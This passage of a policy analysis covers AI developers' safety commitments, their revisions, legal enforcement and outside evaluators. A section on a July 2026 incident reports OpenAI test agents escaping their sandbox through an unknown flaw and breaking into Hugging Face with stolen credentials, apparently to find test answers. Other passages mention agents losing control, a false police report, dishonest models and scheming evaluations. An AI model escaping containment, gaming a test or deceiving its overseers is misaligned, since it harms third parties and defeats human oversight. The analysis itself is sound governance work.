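The main promise from the Seoul summit, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, is easier to check. Most of the large American signatories had published one by then, although xAI's was only a draft. But a company can meet the deadline with a poor framework, so someone also has to judge the contents.

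The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess whether companies keep their commitments. The institute is an American nonprofit best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It has outside experts grade the companies and also sends each company a survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) describes the same approach for the previous edition. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. It uses American university grades, in which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

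| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in December 2025 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral AI | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

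Seven of these nine companies signed the Seoul commitments; Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The signatories' grades for their frameworks run from B- to F, so two years after the summit outsiders could infer very little about the quality of a company's framework from its signature. Mistral, which signed, got the same grade as DeepSeek, which never promised to write a framework.

The experts gave their lowest grades for what the index calls existential safety, where no company did better than a D+. Someone who thinks such dangers are remote would give that area less weight and so rate the leading companies higher. The index also covers practices that some companies never promised, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades also don't certify that a company's models behave safely in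 use.

OpenAI could score 83% in one assessment and a C in the other because the two measured different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had publicly taken the steps it promised, while the institute's experts judged whether its safety work was good enough. The experts' grades depend more on personal judgement than a list of yes-or-no questions does, but experts can mark down a framework that exists but has little substance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the first three places in both assessments.

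### How Anthropic rewrote its framework

The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Anthropic's change is the easiest to follow because the company keeps old versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on its website. The table compares Version 2.2 (2025) with Version 3.0, which replaced it on 24 February 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust in the last row is an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy.

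| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | Anthropic will not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Anthropic will carry out its own safety plans whatever its rivals do, and recommends stricter measures that it won't promise to follow alone |
| Pausing training | Anthropic will pause if a model in training reaches the level that needs stricter security and that security isn't ready | Anthropic will delay development in two situations, which depend on its competitors |
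| A finished model without adequate safeguards | If temporary measures fail, Anthropic will withdraw the model from use or, if the problem is security, delete the weights | No equivalent duty |
| Future safeguards | Tiers of required protection, with details of the higher tiers to follow | Goals in a public roadmap, which are "not hard commitments" |
| Public reporting | Summaries of the tests and safeguards when Anthropic deploys a model | A report every three to six months on the risks of all public models and some internal ones |
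| Outside review | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same check, plus a review of the risk report if it covers the most capable models and omits important information |
| Changing the policy | The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |

Anthropic now promises to disclose more to the public, but it has committed to pausing development in fewer circumstances. The new reports are an improvement because they must cover internal models that the company thinks pose significant extra risks, and explain why the benefits justify those risks. They also give outsiders specific claims to dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said in November that Anthropic's August report understated how much the company's research was speeding up. However, reporting on a dangerous model doesn't prevent a company from training it.

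Anthropic says it made the change because of competition. In version 2.2, it had committed to making its own models acceptably safe whether or not other developers did the same. In version 3.0, Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, those others "would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the problem in the payoff example, where a company that takes care alone gets nothing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) repeats the explanation.

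But Anthropic also wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected to face that choice later.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

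The old text partly supports him. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. But the exception applied only if the other developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world, and Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. In February, Anthropic rewrote the rule without claiming that any competitor had triggered the exception.

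Outsiders had taken the original promise literally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time. Critics such as the index's reviewers think the revision shows that voluntary safety promises are weakening before governments have replaced them with anything lasting.

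The critics are right that the public lost something, because a promise to pause is most useful when rivals are racing ahead, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer requires a pause in that situation. Anthropic's best defence is that, if it wouldn't have stopped alone, publishing a weaker policy was more honest than keeping a stronger one until it broke it. But if it wouldn't have stopped, the earlier promise was worth less than it appeared.

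### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it thinks it has lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

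Neither duty applies if several developers are close together and one of them is careless, which is what a race usually looks like, so Anthropic could then continue. If it relied heavily on the argument that its rivals posed similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve its risk report, which would have to compare its safeguards with theirs. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

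In April, after readers asked about the wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It did so this autumn, when it put off pretraining its next model. But any company is free to pause, whereas the old policy would have let outsiders say that Anthropic had broken its word if it didn't pause.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a similar exception. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is closer to Anthropic's old footnote than to version 3.0, because OpenAI's normal requirements stay in force until a particular rival releases such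 a system. Still, OpenAI decides for itself whether the rival's safeguards are comparable.

There is a good argument for making safety commitments conditional on what competitors do. A company is more likely to keep a promise that doesn't require it to fall behind, and an offer to match careful competitors gives them a reason to be careful. But exceptions can spread. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, a second may lower its own requirements in response, and a third may then cite both to justify doing the same. Each could fully comply with its own framework while protection fell across the industry.

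### Breach, vagueness and revision

A company breaches a promise when it fails to do something the promise clearly required at the time. Documented breaches are rare, and most of those Anthropic has disclosed were small. When the company reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it listed a few ways it had fallen short of the letter of the rules. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for publishing them, but outsiders have few ways to find larger breaches that a company does not disclose, so the true number could be higher.

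Vague promises are much more common. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 combinations, or about a quarter, and Wang and colleagues blame much of this on ambiguous wording. If two careful readers can't agree on whether a company has "empowered" its safety team, it is hard to show that the company has broken its promise. Companies can also interpret vague promises in their own favor. Wang and colleagues rejected two such claims. Meta counted information it had published for everyone as sharing information with other companies and governments, and Salesforce claimed credit for a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws, without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

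Revision is also common, and its effects on the strongest promises have been larger. A proper revision follows the company's own rules for changing the promise, as Anthropic's did in February. If the index's reviewers are right, the four companies with the highest grades have all loosened their promises to pause. Anthropic alone issued eight new versions of its policy between October 2024 and July 2026. Many of the changes were minor, and some made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

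In May 2025, the month in which Anthropic first applied its stricter tier of protection, it narrowed the tier's security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic called the revision minor. The company may have had good technical reasons for it, since stopping trusted employees is very difficult, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as the company had to meet it.

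A company can even revise a commitment in direct response to breaching it. After finishing its evaluations three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between them from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, which is plausible. But someone who read only the new policy would think Anthropic had fully complied.

The notice a company gives before changing a promise is important. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to publish a new policy before any change took effect. Under version 3.0, it may publish the new policy on the day it takes effect. A notice period of a month or two would still let companies correct their mistakes, and would give staff, customers and officials time to object while the old promise was in force.

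## When a commitment can be enforced in law

In the United States, people can sue a company for breaking a public promise only if the claim fits an existing kind of lawsuit, for example because the promise misled customers or formed part of a contract. A document like the Joint Commitment can therefore have signatures and deadlines and still leave courts with little to enforce. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have tried to address this with laws that require developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

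### Four kinds of lawsuit

| Type of claim | Who can sue | What they must prove | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), under section 5 of the FTC Act; state attorneys general and often consumers, under state laws | The company said something likely to mislead reasonable customers about a matter important to them | Orders about future conduct; often refunds or civil penalties under state law |
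| Securities fraud | The Securities and Exchange Commission; investors who bought or sold shares | The company made an important false statement, usually knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show that it cost them money | Penalties for the government; compensation for investors |
| Breach of contract | The other party to the contract | The promise was part of the bargain, and the company broke it | Compensation for losses; occasionally an order to keep the promise |
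| Negligence | People who suffered harm | The company owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly and so caused the harm | Compensation |

Lawyers often combine these claims. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the safety of ChatGPT, alleging deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other things. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 for each violation of its deceptive-practices law.

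### A company that skips a promised test

Suppose a developer's website says, "Before releasing any new model, we will test whether it can help people make biological weapons." The developer sells subscriptions for $20 a month. In June it releases a new model without running the test, and in September an employee tells a journalist.

The FTC would have a fairly good case. It wouldn't need to prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone, because the sentence was still on the website in June and was no longer true. It would need to show that the test mattered to customers, but it generally presumes this when a company makes a specific claim in plain words. The developer could reply that people subscribe for help with email and don't care about virology.

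Even if the FTC wins, the developer might not have to pay much. For a first offence, the FTC can usually get only an order requiring the company to change its behaviour, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it much harder for the agency to get refunds. The large penalties come if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 after allegedly breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

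A state attorney general may be a bigger threat. California's Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may treat each misled customer or each misleading message as a separate violation. If the developer misled 100,000 Californian subscribers, the maximum could be $250 million. Judges can set a much lower figure, but in 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual communications as separate violations.

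A subscriber could also sue under the California law, but only if they had lost money or property because of the deception. Someone who would not have subscribed without the promise might recover $60 for the three months, so a case would be worth bringing only on behalf of many subscribers.

Suppose the developer also sold shares to the public in August and repeated the promise in its prospectus, implying that it was still testing every model. Investors who bought those shares could sue over an important false statement without proving that the company lied deliberately. Investors who sue under the general ban on securities fraud must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

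Under securities law, investors' compensation depends on a fall in the share price. If news of a broken commitment took the shares from $100 to $90, investors might recover up to $10 a share. But they might not mind that the company had skipped a biology test, especially if that brought the product to market sooner, so the risk to other people may never affect the price.

Contract law would probably not help ordinary subscribers. They didn't negotiate for the test, and the terms they accepted probably limit what the developer promises and how much it can owe them. A large customer, such as a hospital group, could do better by insisting on a contract that requires the test, lets it see the results, and lets it leave without penalty if the developer skips the test. Without such a clause, the hospital group would have to show that the missing test caused it a loss.

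A government can also bargain for safety promises. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, California negotiated concessions meant to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). A promise like this is stronger than one on a company's website because a public official negotiated it and has a reason to check that the company keeps it. But a promise to "prioritize" safety would be hard to enforce unless the detailed terms were more precise.

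Negligence is the only one of the four claims designed for people who have never dealt with the company. If a customer used the new model to make a toxin that injured twenty people, the victims could sue without having read the promise, and they could use it as evidence that the developer itself thought a careful company would run the test. But courts don't usually treat a company's own policy as the legal standard of care, partly because that would punish companies for setting themselves high standards.

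Causation would be the hardest thing to prove. The victims would have to show that the test would probably have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back, and that the attacker couldn't easily have got the same help elsewhere. The developer could also blame the attacker, whose crime was a more direct cause of the injuries. Without an injury, no one would have a claim, however reckless the release was.

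### How vague wording and revisions defeat a claim

The developer in the example made its opponents' case easier by wording its commitment clearly. If it had written, "We prioritise appropriate testing of significant new models, and our approach will evolve with the science," it could have argued that the June model wasn't significant, that a shorter test was appropriate, or that its approach had evolved to allow skipping the test.

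Judges often dismiss claims based on statements too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, which they call "puffery". In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a fraud claim by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard. The company had promoted its ethics code while its chief executive was violating it, but the court considered the code an aspiration and not a statement of fact. A court could easily treat a company's "commitment to safety" the same way.

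Disputes about real safety frameworks show how much the wording matters. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* covers findings by the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. The clearest case is xAI's. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It could hardly dispute the figure, so the only question was which models the rule covered.

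OpenAI had more room to argue about GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for hacking ability, and Gallagher writes that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It read the safeguards as necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which OpenAI had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both thought the wording was clear. They may be right, but a judge would have to decide between competing readings of a document that OpenAI wrote for its own use.

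Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said that it had run more before the launch. An outsider would struggle to prove a breach without seeing those evaluations.

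A developer with the right to revise its commitments can remove a promise before breaking it. If the developer in the example had deleted its sentence in May, it would have had no such promise to break in June. People who had already paid might still have a complaint about the change. The FTC took a similar view of privacy in 2004, when it charged a company that had applied a looser privacy policy to data collected under a stricter one. But the argument is weaker for a new model, which nobody had bought when the old promise was in force.

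Companies can therefore protect themselves by wording their commitments loosely and revising them early. A sensible lawyer will advise both, so the threat of lawsuits may make companies more careful but also make their promises vaguer.

### Laws that make a company follow its framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, removes several of these obstacles. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the developer in the example had put its biology test in the framework, skipping the test would be a violation in itself. The attorney general wouldn't have to find a customer who had relied on the promise or someone the model had hurt.

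SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows much the same pattern but gives developers less time to report incidents. The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm and comes with a Code of Practice that developers may sign. The Code is not law, but following it is a straightforward way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. Developers that refuse to sign, as Meta did, have to show compliance by other means.

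| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 arithmetic operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations; the European Commission can also designate smaller models |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm |
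| Outside audits | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it uses outside evaluators | Optional, with similar disclosure | Not compulsory under the Act; the Code asks for outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
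| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; the Commission's power to fine from 2 August 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles the other two state laws, except that it makes audits compulsory. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. It is unclear whether there will be enough qualified auditors by then.

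Illinois went further than California and New York could. CSIS found that California's legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's bill began with a similar requirement, which was removed after fierce opposition. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer state bills in the CSIS comparison includes a shutdown requirement. The laws that passed mostly require what the leading companies were already doing.

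The fines in the state laws are small for companies the size of Anthropic. Gallagher wrote early in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching a rate of $20 billion a year. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million, the Californian maximum, about every 26 minutes. The European maximum, 3 per cent of revenue, would be $600 million. European officials can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, which could cost a developer more than a fine.

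A small fine can still matter if it comes with bad publicity, or if a court counts many violations. But a company choosing between a $1 million penalty and a month's delay to a flagship product would save money by paying the penalty. In the payoff example, the state laws make a developer that races more likely to be caught, but they do little to increase how much it loses if caught.

### The company still writes the standard

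All four laws let developers decide much of what goes into their frameworks. California requires a framework to describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, but the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. The European Code is more demanding because it names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. But each signatory still decides how much of each risk is acceptable.

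A developer that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to write one that is easy to comply with. Gallagher thinks Anthropic did this. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. She describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. If she is right, California can enforce only the vague promises under SB 53, not the detailed ones in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

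The arrangement may have a more innocent purpose, since a company can experiment more freely in a document that doesn't expose it to fines. Anthropic did keep publishing the fuller policy. Still, the law was supposed to turn companies' promises into duties, and a company can avoid much of that by making some of its promises only in a separate document that doesn't expose it to fines.

Compulsory audits alone would not solve the problem. Gallagher writes that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably pass the company, because the framework is easy to satisfy. The Illinois audits could face the same difficulty in 2028.

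Enforcement can also distort the tests. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has written that the company's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a dangerous capability could have forced a very expensive slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to the pressure. But the policy was voluntary, and a legal penalty would presumably add to the pressure at a less careful company.

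Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, sees SB 53's lack of detailed rules as arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. He would rather have technologists take the lead. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but she objects to leaving the job to the companies that have to meet them.

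Ball's argument works well for test methods, which go out of date quickly, but less well for the basic contents of a framework. A law could require every developer to name a measurable threshold for each major risk, say what it will do if a model crosses the threshold, and give notice before relaxing the threshold. Better tests would not make these requirements obsolete. SB 53 requires a developer to explain any important change to its framework, but gives it 30 days to publish the new version. The public may therefore learn of a change after the release it affected.

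Gallagher points to accounting as an alternative. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit, writes the rules for American companies' accounts under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which a government would define the results it wanted and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Such a body could update its tests quickly without belonging to the companies it tests.

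The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration has since asked Congress to override those it considers burdensome. If Congress did so without passing safety rules of its own, the developers' frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States.

### The Hugging Face break-in

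The most serious incident since SB 53 took effect happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the safeguards that normally stop them switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how AI agents running on these models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside. They used it to reach the internet, apparently reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with the test.

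SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report any of this, according to KQED. For most kinds of incident, the law requires a report only when someone is killed or injured, or when a catastrophic risk leads to harm. A risk generally counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report some cases where a model deceives them to get around their controls, but not when this happens during an evaluation designed to draw out that behaviour.

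Lawyers could argue about that last exception, since OpenAI had designed its evaluation to draw out hacking, not an escape from the evaluation itself. Even so, a law that didn't require anyone to report an AI system breaking into another company has a serious gap. Regulators can often learn the most from incidents in which nobody has yet been hurt, which is why aviation regulators collect reports of near misses.

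State attorneys general turned to older laws. Alabama issued a subpoena to OpenAI in August, and a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. California served its own subpoena at the end of September and sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes on its cover, neither of which is SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which also applied to the skipped test in the example. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that it missed or ignored signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped, and did not follow its own internal policies.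 The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

If these allegations are true, California has a stronger deception case than most plaintiffs who sue over safety promises. It is easier to show that a company misdescribed how it currently runs its tests than to show that it made a promise in bad faith. OpenAI may still argue that phrases such as "robust monitoring" are too general to mislead anyone. The exact wording of its assurances, and what its managers knew when they gave them, will probably matter a great deal.

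California's other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the whole community shares. This claim doesn't depend on any promise. A court that finds a nuisance can order the company to end it, which here could mean changing how OpenAI tests its models. But courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. California's courts used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioids. California would have to persuade a judge that break-ins at particular organisations endanger the public as a whole.

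OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). He also said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with the attorney general. The complaint, however, accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Other developers' incidents might weaken the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless, but they would be a poor defence to the claim that it misdescribed its own safeguards.

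Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) covers a wider range of incidents, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. It also cites the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits seek only a court order, not money, and LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes their aim as halting further development.

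Like any private plaintiff under this law, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by ruling that an organisation can qualify if it diverts staff and resources to respond to the practice it is suing over. Winning the order they want will be harder, because a judge may be willing to require better test environments but much less willing to halt the work of five companies while Congress is still debating the rules.

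Both November lawsuits are at an early stage, and no court has yet decided how far a frontier developer is legally bound by its safety assurances. A settlement may resolve the question, but it would bind only the companies that signed it.

### The order that withdrew two models

The federal government has moved much faster than the courts, and without relying on any company's promise. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. CSIS reports that the White House then briefly explored a government review of the most capable models before release. The executive order that Trump issued on 2 June instead called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to new models. It stated that nothing in it authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,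 or permitting requirement".

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos. Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods abroad, but American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national within the United States as an export. Anthropic could not comply in any other way, so it withdrew both models from everyone until 1 July.

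Just Security had argued that the June order could not lawfully have created a licensing system, because it named no statute that allowed one, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. The export controls avoided this problem because Congress had already given the Commerce Department broad power over exports. Congress had also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public notice and court review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it might lose months of sales while waiting for a ruling.

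The government's reasons were also hard to examine. Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation.

OpenAI was the next to deal with the government. On 26 June it introduced GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to widen access as fast as possible. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

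In Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, meaning that it works like one although no law created it. He expands on the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He writes that no single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a developer has good reason to treat a request from officials as an order.

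The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the libertarian Cato Institute reached much the same conclusion. The evidence is strong that the government controlled the timing of the GPT-5.6 launch. The evidence for a system covering every frontier model is weaker, because it comes mainly from two companies in about four weeks. The government may also have had sound reasons. Conner himself allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

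Like Londoño, Conner objects to the lack of published rules. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but has not published it, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats competitors alike. He finds this especially worrying because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Officials could use the same discretion to protect the public, punish a critic or help a favoured company, and the public would find it hard to tell which.

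Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing to make the government release the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

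## What auditors, nonprofits and whistleblowers can check

Much of what the public knows about AI companies' safety work comes from people outside both government and company management. Nonprofits test models and check companies' reports, campaigners go to court, and employees sometimes disclose what they have seen. Very few of them can demand evidence. A plaintiff can get a developer's records through the courts if the case survives long enough, but everyone else depends on what others agree to show them.

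### Six jobs and what each one needs

| Job | Access it needs | Main costs | Who can withhold the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Models before release, ideally with safeguards off and their reasoning visible | Specialist staff, computing power | The developer |
| Auditing claims | Internal documents, data and interviews | Specialist staff, strong security | The developer |
| Publishing comparisons | Public documents and answers to surveys | Researchers, expert reviewers | Companies, by publishing little or not replying |
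| Bringing lawsuits | A client with a legal claim, then the company's records | Lawyers, often for years | A judge, by dismissing the case early |
| Protecting informants | Contact with employees | Lawyers, secure communications | Employers, through confidentiality rules and the threat of dismissal |
| Speaking for the public when officials draft rules | Drafts, meetings and time to respond | Policy staff | Whoever runs the drafting |

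Donors can stop any of this work by ending a grant. Companies can pay for testing and auditing instead, but then they control the budget of the people whose job is to find fault with them.

Even published comparisons depend partly on companies' cooperation. The AI Safety Index draws on a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) can't make companies answer. In it, OpenAI said that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. METR got more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Four companies let the nonprofit examine their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored them. In return, each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish.

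### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

Outside testers used to examine a nearly finished model shortly before its release, as the AI safety lab Apollo Research did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo tested the model for deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal that the model's overseers don't share).

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests are not enough. Some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. The risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence of how it acts elsewhere. The Hugging Face break-in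 happened during development, so testing the finished model could not have prevented it.

Two short exercises this year suggest that auditors can find much more when they have inside access. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the other, a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. METR says both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

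### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to give embedded assessors "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a team from METR this access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

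| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Its own conclusions, minus non-public information that Anthropic removes |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, minus confidential details |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) | Its own findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
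| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception and manipulation | A report on released models only, minus confidential details |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The computations inside a model during training | Some findings as the work goes on, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

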